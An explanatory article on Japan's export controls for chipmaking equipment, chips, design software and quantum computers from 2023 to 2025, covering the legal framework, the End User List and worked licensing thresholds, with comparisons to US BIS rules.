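# Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls and End User List since 2023

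## How do Japan's control list and End User List work?

Japan restricts the export of goods and technology that could help a foreign government or a terrorist group build weapons. To export them, a company needs a licence from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which writes the detailed rules and decides on applications. The controls cover nuclear parts, chemicals, missile components, machine tools and many other items. In July 2023 METI extended them to 23 kinds of equipment for making advanced chips, and has since added more machines, some chips, chip design software and parts for quantum computers.

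Japan restricts exports through list controls and catch-all controls. List controls require a licence for anything that meets a published technical specification, regardless of destination. Catch-all controls can require a licence for almost anything else, depending on the buyer or the intended use. METI's End User List, a register of foreign organisations of concern, is part of the catch-all controls and does not affect whether a product is on the control list.

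### The layers of the law

Japan's export controls are based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA) of 1949. The act treats free trade as the default, and its first article allows only the "minimum necessary control" of foreign transactions, as reproduced in *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Law* (2020), an outline from Japan's mission to the United Nations. Article 48 lets the government require licences for goods, and Article 25 for technology. FEFTA leaves the naming of products to two cabinet orders, the Export Trade Control Order for goods and the Foreign Exchange Order for technology.

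METI's *Security Export Control Guidance [Introduction]* (2025) counts design drawings, training, consulting and computer programs as "technology", so a chip design program falls under the second order even if nothing physical is shipped. An email can require a licence, as can a file on a cloud server that foreign engineers are able to open. A conversation inside Japan can also require one if the listener is a non-resident or, since May 2022, a resident under strong foreign influence, such as someone who gets a quarter or more of their income from a foreign government.

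Appended Table 1 of Japan's *Cabinet Order on Export Trade Control* (1949) lists the goods. Rows 1 to 15 are the control list, and row 16 is the catch-all. The headings are broad. For example, row 7, on electronics, has an entry for equipment that makes or tests semiconductor devices but gives no numerical specifications. Those are in a lower-level ministerial ordinance that METI can amend by itself. METI's notices, a level below the ordinance, set out how the ministry interprets the terms and how exporters should judge doubtful cases.

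Adding a new heading to the order requires a Cabinet decision, while adding a specification under an existing heading requires only a change to the ordinance. For example, the decision METI announced in its *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Foreign Exchange* (2025) added cryogenic refrigeration equipment to row 7.

The July 2023 rule changed only the ordinance. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) explains that the heading for chipmaking equipment already existed, so METI could raise the number of controlled categories under it from 10 to 33 without amending FEFTA or the cabinet order. METI published the draft on 31 March 2023, issued the final text on 23 May and put it into force on 23 July. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment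 and Technology* (2023) groups the 23 new types into cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and testing. Some concern only extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to make the most advanced chips. One such entry covers machines that coat wafers with the light-sensitive film for it. Others are defined by a physical result, such as wet etching tools that remove silicon germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon. METI's *Trends in export and investment control policies by major countries* gives the purpose as international peace and security. Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang add that the United States had asked Japan and the Netherlands for restrictions similar to its own of October 2022. METI has since added more items to the 23 introduced by this rule.

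### One machine, from order to customs

Suppose a Japanese company has sold a lithography scanner, the machine that projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, to a chip plant in China. Its first job is classification: does the machine meet any specification on the list? The company does this itself, with a spreadsheet of all the entries that METI publishes. For scanners whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, the 2023 test is

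$$\frac{0.25 \times \text{wavelength in nanometres}}{\text{numerical aperture}} \leq 45$$

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and a higher value means finer patterns. With 193-nanometre light, a machine meets the test once its aperture reaches about 1.07. No lens working in air can exceed 1, so at this wavelength the entry covers immersion scanners, which keep a film of water between lens and wafer. An immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 scores 35.7 and needs an export licence, while a dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 scores 51.9 and does not need one unless another entry covers it.

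The exporter is responsible for a mistake at this stage. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) describes a violation by a firm that relied on a manufacturer's certificate stating that the goods were not on the control list. The certificate was wrong, and METI concluded that the exporter should have checked again. A trading company that ships another company's machine has the same responsibility.

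If the scanner is on the list, the company screens the customer and the intended use, then applies to METI electronically. According to *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the application includes the contract or purchase order and drawings of the plant's layout, and METI may also ask for an end-use certificate from the buyer. METI aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time the applicant spends correcting documents. It can grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse. A licence normally lasts six months, and customs officers check for it before the goods leave. Exporting without a licence can bring up to ten years in prison. A company can be fined up to one billion yen or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher, and METI can also ban it from exporting for up to three years.

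Japan has less control over a machine once it has left the country under a licence. Hogan Lovells found no general Japanese restriction on re-export in the 2023 rules, though METI can get the exporter to agree to report if the machine is later moved.

### All destinations, but not the same licence

The right-hand column of Appended Table 1 lists the destinations each row covers, and for rows 2 to 15 the entry is "All regions". The introduction to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the 2023 rule applies regardless of destination, though much of the press treated it as a rule about China. An immersion scanner needs a licence for export to South Korea, Taiwan or the United States, just as it does for China.

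What varies is how hard the licence is to get. The default is one licence per contract, but a company with good internal controls can obtain a bulk licence that covers many shipments. Three kinds matter here. A general bulk licence covers less sensitive items going to Group A countries, the 27 states in Appended Table 3 of the Export Trade Control Order whose own controls METI considers strict. A special general bulk licence reaches some destinations outside Group A, and the exporter must have a compliance programme and accept an on-site inspection. A specific bulk licence covers repeat sales to one established customer. Nakagawa and colleagues set out which of them METI would offer for the 23 new types:

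| Destination | The equipment, and technology for using it | Technology for designing and making it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, such as the United States | General or special general | Specific |
| A second group with eased treatment | Special general | Specific |
| A third group, such as China | Specific | Specific |
| A fourth group, such as North Korea | None | None |

A rule that names no country can therefore still burden mainly China. A supplier can ship to American plants under a standing permit, but must apply separately and wait before making a first sale to a new Chinese customer. For the know-how to build these machines (right-hand column), METI offers even American partners only the narrow customer-by-customer licence.

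Before October 2025, Group A membership also exempted exports to member countries from the catch-all controls. South Korea regained both benefits on 21 July 2023, two days before the equipment rule took effect, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023). Japan had moved to remove it from the group in 2019. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises exporters on these rules, explained at the time that for list-controlled goods, removal ended only the general bulk licences, and careful exporters could keep using the other kinds.

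Taiwan is not in Group A. Hogan Lovells nevertheless counts it among 42 countries and territories with a simpler procedure for the 23 types, which would put it in the second row of the table. (The firm describes all 42 as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls. Taiwan is not a member.)

### Goods that are not on the list

The dry scanner falls below the threshold, so the control list doesn't cover it, but the catch-all controls might still apply if it is sent to the same Chinese plant. These controls cover nearly all unlisted goods, with exceptions such as food and timber. The description below covers the controls as they stood before METI widened them in October 2025.

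Under the rules on weapons of mass destruction, an exporter had to apply for a licence if METI sent it a notice, if it learned of a risk that the goods would go into such weapons, or if the buyer had a record of working on them or appeared on the End User List. The rules covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles and drones that deliver them.

The duty was much narrower for conventional weapons. An exporter had to act on its own knowledge of a risky end use only for ten countries under a United Nations arms embargo, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea. For China and most other countries outside Group A, an exporter had to apply for a license only if METI told it to, even if it suspected its scanner would make chips for artillery or radar. This was a large gap, given that people now discuss the system mainly in connection with Chinese military technology.

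METI has published the End User List since the catch-all controls began in April 2002. Each entry gives an organisation's name, its country and the type of weapon that causes concern. METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025) brought the total to 748 organisations. METI wrote in the review that the list "is not an embargo list", but an exporter with a listed customer must apply for a licence unless it is evident that the goods will not go into weapons of mass destruction or missiles.

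The exporter initially decides what is evident. METI provides a checklist for this and a separate watch list of 41 kinds of sensitive but unlisted goods, which names the weapons each could be used for. Titanium alloys, for example, are matched with nuclear weapons and missiles. If a buyer's entry on the End User List names nuclear weapons and the order is for titanium alloys, the two match and the exporter should be cautious. If the exporter cannot tell either way, it must apply for a license.

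Putting a chipmaker on the End User List added no licence requirement for an immersion scanner, which already needed a licence. It mattered for the dry scanner and for spare parts and materials that weren't on the control list, but an exporter could still ship these without asking METI if it had good evidence that the plant made only consumer chips.

The US Entity List, maintained by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), works differently. BIS can list an organisation on broad national security or foreign policy grounds, as METI notes in its survey of other countries' controls. Suppliers then need BIS's permission to export to that organisation, and have no equivalent right to decide for themselves that the sale is harmless. The US rules also cover re-exports of American products, and the foreign direct product rule extends them to some goods made abroad with US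 technology or software. BIS first aimed this power at the Chinese company Huawei in May 2020. The difference is partly one of legal authority. Wolf and Weinstein, writing in the trade journal *WorldECR*, argued that the laws of US allies did not permit controls on unlisted items against particular users except for purposes tied to weapons of mass destruction, non-proliferation or arms embargoes. If so, METI could not have copied the Entity List simply by adding names to its own list.

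### Why Japan adds items without waiting for agreement

Most of Japan's control list comes from four groups of supplier states, which negotiate common lists that Japan writes into its own tables. Row 2 is based on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (founded in 1978, 48 countries). Rows 3 and 3-2 come from the Australia Group (1985, 42 countries and the European Union), which deals with chemical and biological weapons, and row 4 comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987, 35 countries). The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996, 42 countries) covers conventional weapons and civilian technology that can be used for them. Its lists are the source of rows 5 to 13, which include electronics and computers, as well as row 15 and the arms entries.

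Export controls on chips fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any addition to the control list. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* notes that the group has no mechanism for expelling a member and that any attempt would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the group has failed to adopt several major proposals, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

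Talks on new items are often slow even without a Russian veto, according to SIPRI. CSIS says adding a technology can take up to three years, a long time in chipmaking, with only one plenary meeting a year. Members still used the meetings to discuss controls on semiconductors, quantum computers and 3D printing that they could not adopt as a group.

Instead, governments adopted those controls one by one under national law. Spain did so in June 2023, France in March 2024 and the United Kingdom in April 2024, according to METI. CSIS lists Canada, the United States, Japan and Norway among those that followed later in 2024. Japan's stated aim was to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". Under FEFTA, METI can add a specification to the ordinance whether or not the 41 other member governments have agreed to it, and exporters need the same licence either way.

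## What did Japan add in 2024, and did it move before the United States?

In July 2024 METI added five kinds of technology to the control list: electron microscopes for imaging chips, software that reconstructs a chip's layout from the images, know-how for gate-all-around transistors, chips that work near absolute zero, and quantum computers. The United States adopted controls on all five that September. Japan published its rule 60 days earlier, but the US controls took effect two days before Japan's. Several European countries had acted before either.

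### From the April plan to the September start

The plan was a response to the deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement. On 24 April 2024, a METI advisory subcommittee recommended that Japan stop waiting for consensus on items whose technical details Wassenaar members had already worked out. It wanted Japan to work with allies and other like-minded states to control such items early and at about the same time, so that exporters in different countries would face similar rules.

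METI published a draft two days later. According to CISTEC's *「貨物等省令」の一部改正案等に対する意見募集について（速報）改訂版* (2024), METI wrote that the additions reflected discussions in the international regimes and that several countries had already taken similar measures. CISTEC thought this was probably the first time like-minded states had worked together to get around the Wassenaar problem. DatacenterDynamics, citing Bloomberg, reported that even exports to South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan would need licences.

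METI issued the final ordinance on 8 July, and it took effect on Sunday 8 September. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2024) gives that date, as do METI's English slides from that October. Baker McKenzie's *日本政府、量子計算機を含む機微技術に係るリスト規制を改正* has 9 September in its English text but 8 September in the Japanese text on the same page. METI's slides have four new items rather than the five in this account, apparently because METI treats the software as part of the microscope entry.

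### Microscopes and software for copying chips

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and can show details far too small to see with light. Chip plants use these microscopes to look for defects, but they can also help an engineer copy a chip. The engineer strips the chip down one layer at a time, photographs each layer and works out the circuit from the pictures. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS gave this kind of reverse engineering as the reason for its own version of the control.

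METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) sets out the legal text. A microscope designed for imaging chips needs an export licence if it meets all seven of these conditions:

- The stage, which holds the sample, has a positioning accuracy finer than 30 nanometres.
- A laser interferometer can measure the stage's position.
- The microscope can calibrate the position of its field of view against laser measurements.
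- It can collect and store images of more than 200 million pixels.
- Neighbouring fields overlap by less than 5% in each direction when it takes the images.
- They overlap by less than 50 nanometres when it joins the images.
- The accelerating voltage is above 21 kilovolts.

Together, these conditions describe a machine that can photograph a large area of a chip in tiles and fit the tiles together accurately. The entry covers only microscopes that meet all of them. METI also exempts microscopes that load wafers from the standard carriers used in chip plants, which should keep most production-line inspection tools off the list.

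The software entry covers programs designed to extract layout data from the microscope's images, line up the layers and produce either a multilayer GDSII file (a standard format for chip layouts) or a netlist (a record of a circuit's components and the connections between them). The entry has no numerical threshold. It does not cover ordinary chip design software, which starts from an engineer's design instead of images of a finished chip.

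### Know-how for gate-all-around transistors

A transistor is a switch, and its gate is the part that turns the current on and off. In a FinFET, which chipmakers used for earlier generations of advanced chips, the gate covers three sides of the channel, a thin fin of silicon. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which gives better control of the current. BIS expects chips with these transistors to use less power and tolerate radiation better, and it mentions artificial intelligence and military applications among their uses.

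Japan's entry covers the technology needed to design or make chips with these transistors, but not the finished chips. It includes process recipes, which are the settings for a particular production step, but excludes software. The entry defines the transistors by their structure, with no threshold in nanometres.

METI made two exceptions. One covers information used to qualify or maintain tools, so a Japanese equipment maker can send a maintenance manual to a South Korean plant without a licence under this entry, but it needs one to send a recipe required for making gate-all-around transistors. The other covers process design kits, the files that chip plants give customers for designing chips for a particular production process, unless the kit contains libraries for chips on the control list.

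### Cryogenic chips and quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which in some designs work only at extremely low temperatures. Superconducting processors typically operate at 0.02 degrees above absolute zero or less, according to BIS. Ordinary control chips work only down to about −40 °C and would also warm the processor, so engineers keep them at a distance and connect them with cables. More qubits require more cables, which makes larger machines harder to build.

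Cryogenic CMOS chips are meant to solve this. CMOS is the usual way of building chips, and the cryogenic kind can work inside the refrigerator. Japan controls CMOS chips designed to operate at or below −268.65 °C (4.5 degrees above absolute zero), unless an older entry already covers them. BIS uses the same temperature limit.

For the computers themselves, METI combines the number of qubits with the error rate of the controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gate, an operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another:

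| Usable physical qubits | Needs a licence if the average C-NOT error is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | any value |

At an error rate of 0.2%, a machine with 250 qubits needs a licence but one with 150 does not. BIS, whose controls also start at 34 qubits, explains that larger machines can tolerate more errors and still correct or mitigate them. A small machine with very good qubits may also be easier to scale up than a large one with poor qubits, so a control based only on the number of qubits would miss it.

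Only physical qubits count towards the total, so combining many of them into one error-corrected "logical" qubit doesn't change the machine's position in the table. METI leaves out quantum annealers, a different type of machine used mainly for optimisation problems, however many qubits they have.

The entry also covers qubit chips, control components and measuring devices specially designed for a controlled computer. The related technology controls apply to designing and making these parts but do not mention know-how for the complete machine. The US rule makes the same distinction.

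### Seven machine entries revised to match US rules

The July ordinance also changed the specifications for seven of the 23 machine types from 2023. With these changes, Japan clearly followed the United States. METI said it had considered other countries' latest controls and wanted a level playing field. CISTEC compared the texts and found that the changes closed the gaps between these entries and existing US ones.

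Japan sometimes loosened its controls to match the US rules. The 2023 entry for immersion scanners, described earlier, had only an optical test. Since September 2024 it has covered only scanners that also have an overlay error, the misalignment between one printed pattern and the next, of 2.4 nanometres or less. A scanner that meets the optical test but has an overlay error of 3 nanometres no longer needs a licence under this entry.

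Other changes extended the controls to more equipment. METI added machines that deposit cobalt by electroless plating, and vertical furnaces for certain films of silicon and carbon. For one type of atomic layer deposition machine, it lowered the temperature threshold for the vessel holding the source chemical from 45 °C to 30 °C. Several of the remaining edits only clarified the wording.

### The US rule of September 2024

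BIS published its interim final rule on 6 September, and it took effect the same day. The rule covers all five of Japan's additions and many other items. Its quantum entries include low-noise signal amplifiers, powerful cryogenic cooling systems, equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures, and silicon and germanium enriched in particular isotopes. Japan added cooling and related parts in 2025. The rule also covers metal 3D printers, coatings for engine parts, masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography and dry etching machines.

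Like Japan's list controls, the new US controls apply to every destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said it would normally approve applications to export to a group of close partners, normally refuse those for groups of countries that include China, and decide the rest case by case. Exporters shipping the quantum items to the partner group had until 5 November to comply.

BIS also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). A US company can use it to ship an item without an individual licence if the destination country has an equivalent control on that item. The exception covers re-exports between qualifying countries too. At the same time, BIS closed most of its other licence exceptions for these items, which gave foreign governments a commercial reason to adopt the same controls.

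Eligibility for License Exception IEC depends on the item as well as the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) shows that on 6 September Japan qualified only for dry etching machines and some related software. On 17 September BIS added the microscopes, the layout software, gate-all-around technology, cryogenic CMOS and quantum computers. Its *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) explains that the change was made to match Japan's own implementation.

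Japan remained ineligible for the exception on items it had not yet controlled. After 17 September an American company could use the exception to send a quantum computer to a customer in Japan. It still had to apply for a licence to send the same customer a cryogenic wafer tester, though BIS would normally grant one.

BIS was more lenient about foreign staff working in the United States. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as an export, and BIS feared that a strict rule would damage American quantum research, since more than half of US degrees in quantum-related fields go to temporary residents. BIS therefore issued a general licence that lets employers share quantum technology with staff from countries such as China if they report to BIS each year. A similar licence for gate-all-around technology covers only people already employed on 6 September.

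### Was Japan following Washington?

Japan published its draft controls on these five items 133 days before the US text appeared, and METI set their September start date in July, before the US exception existed. These dates don't support the view that Japan simply copied a US rule. Four European countries also acted before the US text appeared. Spain, France and the United Kingdom had done so by April 2024, and Germany's controls took effect on 23 July, according to VATupdate's *21st Amendment to Foreign Trade Regulation* (2024).

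| Country | National controls in place | Eligible for the US exception for quantum computers from |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | June 2023 | 6 September 2024 |
| France | March 2024 | 6 September 2024 |
| United Kingdom | April 2024 | 6 September 2024 |
| Germany | 23 July 2024 | 6 September 2024 |
| Canada | by 6 September 2024 | 6 September 2024 |
| United States | 6 September 2024 | – |
| Japan | 8 September 2024 | 17 September 2024 |
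| Netherlands | by 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024 |

For Canada and the Netherlands, the middle column gives only the latest possible date, inferred from their eligibility for the US exception. The national lists differ slightly. Spain, for example, qualified for the exception on four of Japan's five additions but not on cryogenic CMOS.

METI and the other governments were probably working from a shared draft that Wassenaar had failed to adopt. In a question-and-answer document from CISTEC (2024), an exporter quotes an English source text, numbered 3.A.1.a.15, for Japan's cryogenic CMOS entry. The Wassenaar lists use that numbering style, whereas the US entry is 3A901. A shared draft would also explain why the thresholds match so closely.

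The United States may still have influenced Japan's controls. BIS said its own controls resulted from "extensive discussions with international partners", so METI may well have known in April what Washington was planning. The start dates of 6 and 8 September also look coordinated, and the METI subcommittee had recommended that governments act at about the same time. The published rules don't show who first proposed the five items, and it could have been the United States.

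Japan also influenced US controls on dry etching machines. It had required licences to export its listed types to any destination since July 2023. BIS did not introduce worldwide licensing for its own dry etching entries until September 2024, when it wrote that some items in that part of its list mirrored allies' controls. Japan can fairly be said to have followed Washington on the seven revised machine entries, but the five new items look more like a joint project in which Japan published its controls before the United States and after several European countries.

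### A duty to report technology transfers

METI's other measure of 2024 covered know-how that is not on the control list. The April subcommittee worried that technology a company transfers for civilian use could later end up in weapons if its owner or purpose changed. A government can tighten controls on goods when a problem appears, but it can't easily recover know-how that has left the country. On 30 October METI therefore created a duty to report certain transfers in advance, effective 30 December.

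The duty covers fields in which Japan has a strong or indispensable position, other countries want the technology and METI sees a risk of military use over time. CISTEC's *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2025) counts 15 technologies in the first batch. They include the design or manufacture of:

- multilayer ceramic capacitors, and the acoustic wave filters that select radio frequencies
- electrolytic copper foil, dielectric film and barium titanate powder, which go into electronic components
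- photoresists, the light-sensitive materials for printing chip patterns, and metal targets for coating wafers
- scanning and transmission electron microscopes

The reporting duty also covers methods for making and firing the precursors of carbon fibre and silicon carbide fibre. METI is concerned that the fibres could be used in fighter aircraft and missiles, and the electronic parts in weapons and military communications. The microscope category is much broader than the July entry, which covered only machines for imaging chips that met all seven conditions. If technology is already on the control list, the exporter applies for a licence instead of reporting.

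A company must report before signing a contract to provide one of these technologies abroad as part of an investment in a foreign company, a contract manufacturing deal or another business activity. CISTEC's *「技術管理強化のための官民対話スキーム」に関する改正貿易外省令、告示の公布について* (2024) covers METI's answers on borderline cases. Buying shares in a foreign company does not by itself require a report, because the duty applies to transferring technology. A patent licence without practical know-how is exempt, as are basic research and technology used only for inspection, testing or quality assurance.

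Suppose a Japanese capacitor maker's foreign subsidiary hires a factory in another foreign country. The parent may have to file a report if its head office in Japan supplies the drawings needed for production, but not if the subsidiary uses its own drawings. The factory can then increase output using the same technology without a new report, but an upgrade that needs further know-how from Japan may require one.

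After receiving a report, METI discusses safeguards with the company. The company might, for instance, restrict access to the most important technology or take a larger stake in a joint venture to gain more control. If METI is still worried, it can send a notice requiring the company to apply for a licence under the catch-all controls. METI amended the legal test for such notices to expressly include the risk that a recipient will fail to look after the technology properly.

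METI normally decides within 30 days whether to send a notice, but this is a working target and does not legally stop the company from signing a contract or transferring technology in the meantime. To avoid confusion, CISTEC proposed requiring reports at least 30 days before a contract, but METI replied that this would make the rule stricter than the draft. Companies still face some uncertainty because METI can demand a licence application after the contract is signed if the transfer has not yet happened. It can do the same for unlisted technology that companies did not have to report.

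METI says it aims to manage transfers, not stop them. Companies that forget to report can expect guidance first, with penalties possible in serious cases. CISTEC complained that the ordinance and notice say almost nothing about the dialogue, the central part of the scheme, and asked for a full set of operating rules. METI agreed only to consider it. Another commenter warned that Japanese companies would be at a disadvantage if foreign rivals had equally advanced technology but no similar duty. METI answered that it would approach other governments where necessary.

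On 9 June 2025 METI added manufacturing technology for titanium sponge (the raw form of the metal), storage batteries and the separators in lithium-ion batteries, among other items. According to CISTEC's December 2025 review, a further batch, including technology for making displays and endoscopes, was due on 14 January 2026. METI has told industry that it will remove technologies when they no longer need this scrutiny, though both updates made the list longer.

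## Which chipmaking machines did Japan add in May 2025, and how closely do they match the US rule of December 2024?

On 28 May 2025 Japan added ten groups of chipmaking machines to its control list, along with the masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. All of them already had a counterpart on the US list, usually with the same numbers, and the United States had published most of those counterparts almost six months earlier. The two texts differ in places, and Japan left out two groups of machines that the US rule covers.

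Most of the US entries come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). This rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had until 31 December to comply with the new equipment entries. METI published its draft ordinance on 31 January 2025 and took comments until 1 March, according to CISTEC. It issued the final version on 3 April. The machines and masks fitted under existing headings, so adding them did not require a Cabinet decision.

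### The count of "21 items"

Press reports described the whole package as "21 items". METI's overview doesn't give that total, but it matches CISTEC's breakdown of the draft: 15 items for advanced chips, four for quantum computers and two others (metal 3D printers and high-temperature coatings).

METI's overview gives the same 15 if one counts the ten groups of machines, the EUV masks, one entry for advanced chips and three for design programs. That total leaves out computers that contain those chips, which METI lists on a separate line, as well as a chemical weapons precursor, a toxin and iodine pentafluoride. In all, METI marks 25 lines as additions.

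The ten groups contain 17 specifications in all, with five in the deposition group, three in the etching group, two in the metrology group and one in each of the other seven.

### Two US tiers and one Japanese list

BIS put most of its new machine controls in two entries. Entry 3B001 now covers the machines that BIS considers to be used only to make advanced chips or designed specifically for that purpose. Exporters need a licence to send most of these machines to any customer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

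BIS created the other entry, 3B993, for machines that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in older production. BIS decided that these machines did not justify a countrywide licence requirement or a presumption of refusal. The controls on them depend largely on the customer and what the plant makes.

METI requires a licence to export any machine on its list, whatever the buyer makes and wherever it is. For example, a Japanese company needs one to sell a millisecond annealing machine, which BIS put in 3B993, to a Chinese plant that makes chips for washing machines, or to send the same machine to Germany. BIS deliberately avoided such a blanket requirement, so Japan's formal licence requirement covers more sales of these machines than the US one, although METI may grant the licence.

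Japan's heading may also cover more parts than the US headings, because it includes parts and accessories for all the listed manufacturing machines. The US heading for 3B001 similarly includes specially designed components, but the heading for 3B993 names only equipment.

### Lithography: upgrades, imprinting and EUV

METI did not add a new type of optical scanner in 2025. It added devices that upgrade existing immersion scanners. A device needs a licence if it meets all these conditions:

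- It brings the scanner's resolution figure to 45 nanometres or less.
- It brings the overlay error to 2.4 nanometres or less.
- It raises the number of wafers the scanner processes per hour by an average of at least 1%.

The resolution figure is the one METI has used for scanners since 2023, and BIS calculates it with the same factor of 0.25. A 193-nanometre scanner with an aperture of 1.35, which scores 35.7, is well under 45 before anyone upgrades it, so in practice the overlay condition matters more. Suppose its overlay error is 3.0 nanometres. Since September 2024 it has not needed a licence under the scanner entry. An upgrade kit that cuts the error to 2.3 nanometres and raises output from 250 to 253 wafers an hour, an increase of 1.2%, does need one. METI explains in a note that the output condition also applies to scanners that reach the listed performance only with the kit installed.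 (Read very strictly, no kit could bring the resolution figure "down" to 45 if it already stood at 35.7, but that reading would leave the entry covering almost nothing.)

The US entry is simpler and broader. It covers anything designed to raise the output of a listed scanner by more than 1%, whether or not overlay improves. A kit that only made a listed scanner faster could therefore fall under the US entry but, on a literal reading, not the Japanese one. The US entry also covers upgrades for EUV scanners, while Japan's covers only those for immersion machines.

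Imprint lithography presses a patterned template into a soft layer on the wafer instead of projecting light onto it. Japan's new entry covers imprint machines with an overlay accuracy of 4.0 nanometres or better. BIS splits the same range between two entries, with machines better than 1.5 nanometres in 3B001 and those above 1.5 and up to 4.0 in 3B993. Read literally, neither US entry covers a machine at exactly 1.5 nanometres, though Japan's does.

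The other two additions in this area concern EUV. One is pattern-shaping machines, which correct a pattern after an EUV scanner has printed it. They trim or rebuild its edges with ions, other particles or light aimed at the wafer from an angle. Japan and the United States both control any machine designed for this, with no numerical threshold.

EUV masks carry the circuit pattern that the scanner prints. Japan controls masks made from a type of blank that was already on its list, including masks with an attached pellicle (a thin protective film). The US had already introduced a worldwide control on these masks in September 2024, before its December rule.

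### Doping and etching

Both Japan and the US control plasma-doping machines that have a radio-frequency power source and a pulsed direct-current source and can implant n-type or p-type dopants, the two kinds used in transistors. METI excludes machines for wafers smaller than 300 millimetres, and the US entry is for 300-millimetre wafers. Dopants are elements that chipmakers add to silicon in small amounts to change how it conducts electricity. A conventional ion implanter fires a beam of dopant ions at the wafer. In plasma doping, the ions come from a plasma, an electrically charged gas, and BIS says this lets them reach the side walls of three-dimensional transistors such as FinFETs and gate-all-around devices.

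Etching removes material, and the new etching entries use the aspect ratio, which is the depth of a hole or trench divided by its width. Two of the entries concern through-silicon vias, vertical connections through a chip that allow several chips to be stacked. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in most AI processors, uses these vias.

One entry on vias covers the machines that etch the holes. A machine needs a licence if it etches silicon at more than 7 micrometres a minute, makes holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, and keeps the variation in depth across the wafer to 2% or less. The US rule uses the same values, and BIS believes that the 10:1 ratio describes advanced packaging but not older processes.

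METI also specifies how to calculate the variation:

$$\frac{\text{greatest depth} - \text{smallest depth}}{\text{greatest depth} + \text{smallest depth}}$$

If the holes on a wafer range from 98 to 102 micrometres deep, the result is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%, and the machine meets this part of the test. An exporter who divided the 4-micrometre spread by the average depth of 100 would get 4% and wrongly conclude that the machine was exempt. The US entry sets the 2% limit without giving a formula.

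The second via entry covers machines for a later step, when the manufacturer removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the ends of the vias. Under both the Japanese and US rules, controlled machines must have at least two independent radio-frequency sources and two independent gas sources. They must also be able to compensate for uneven wafer thickness and detect when they have reached the vias.

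The remaining etching entry targets the production of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Each DRAM cell stores a bit in a capacitor, and manufacturers fit more cells on a chip by making the capacitors narrower and deeper. Japan and the United States both control machines that etch holes in insulating material with an aspect ratio (depth to width) above 30 and an opening narrower than 40 nanometres.

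### Depositing metals and insulators

METI added five kinds of deposition machine, two of them for metals. One deposits tungsten by physical vapour deposition, which transfers material from a solid source onto the wafer. Exporting it requires a licence if it has electromagnets to guide the ions and is specially designed to fill features at least three times as deep as they are wide. According to BIS, these machines make pure tungsten contacts, which helps counter the high electrical resistance of very small connections.

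The molybdenum and ruthenium machines use atomic layer deposition, which builds a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time. Both lists cover them if the source of the metal compound can operate above 75 °C and the chamber uses a hydrogen-containing gas at a pressure of at least 4 kilopascals. BIS wants to restrict the machines because advanced memory chips use these low-resistance metals. Some plants keep the metal compounds in a separate area because they are toxic, and both governments wrote a note covering this.

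The other three kinds deposit insulators or carbon:

- **Insulation between metal lines.** The machine deposits a film at below 500 °C and cures it with ultraviolet light on the same platform. The film's dielectric constant, a measure of how much electrical energy it can store, must be below 3.0.
- **Carbon films.** The machine uses chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react to leave a solid film, and the carbon is denser than 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre. Chipmakers use such films as "hard masks", which protect parts of the wafer during etching.
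- **Insulation for DRAM capacitors.** The machine injects liquid metal compounds and deposits a film with a dielectric constant above 35 in features more than 50 times as deep as they are wide.

Two of these entries differ slightly from the US text. For DRAM, METI's entry covers machines that use "two or more" metal compounds, while the US entry covers those that use "more than two". A machine that uses exactly two therefore needs a licence in Japan but falls outside the literal US text. The US wording may be a drafting error, since BIS's explanation of the entry refers to two compounds.

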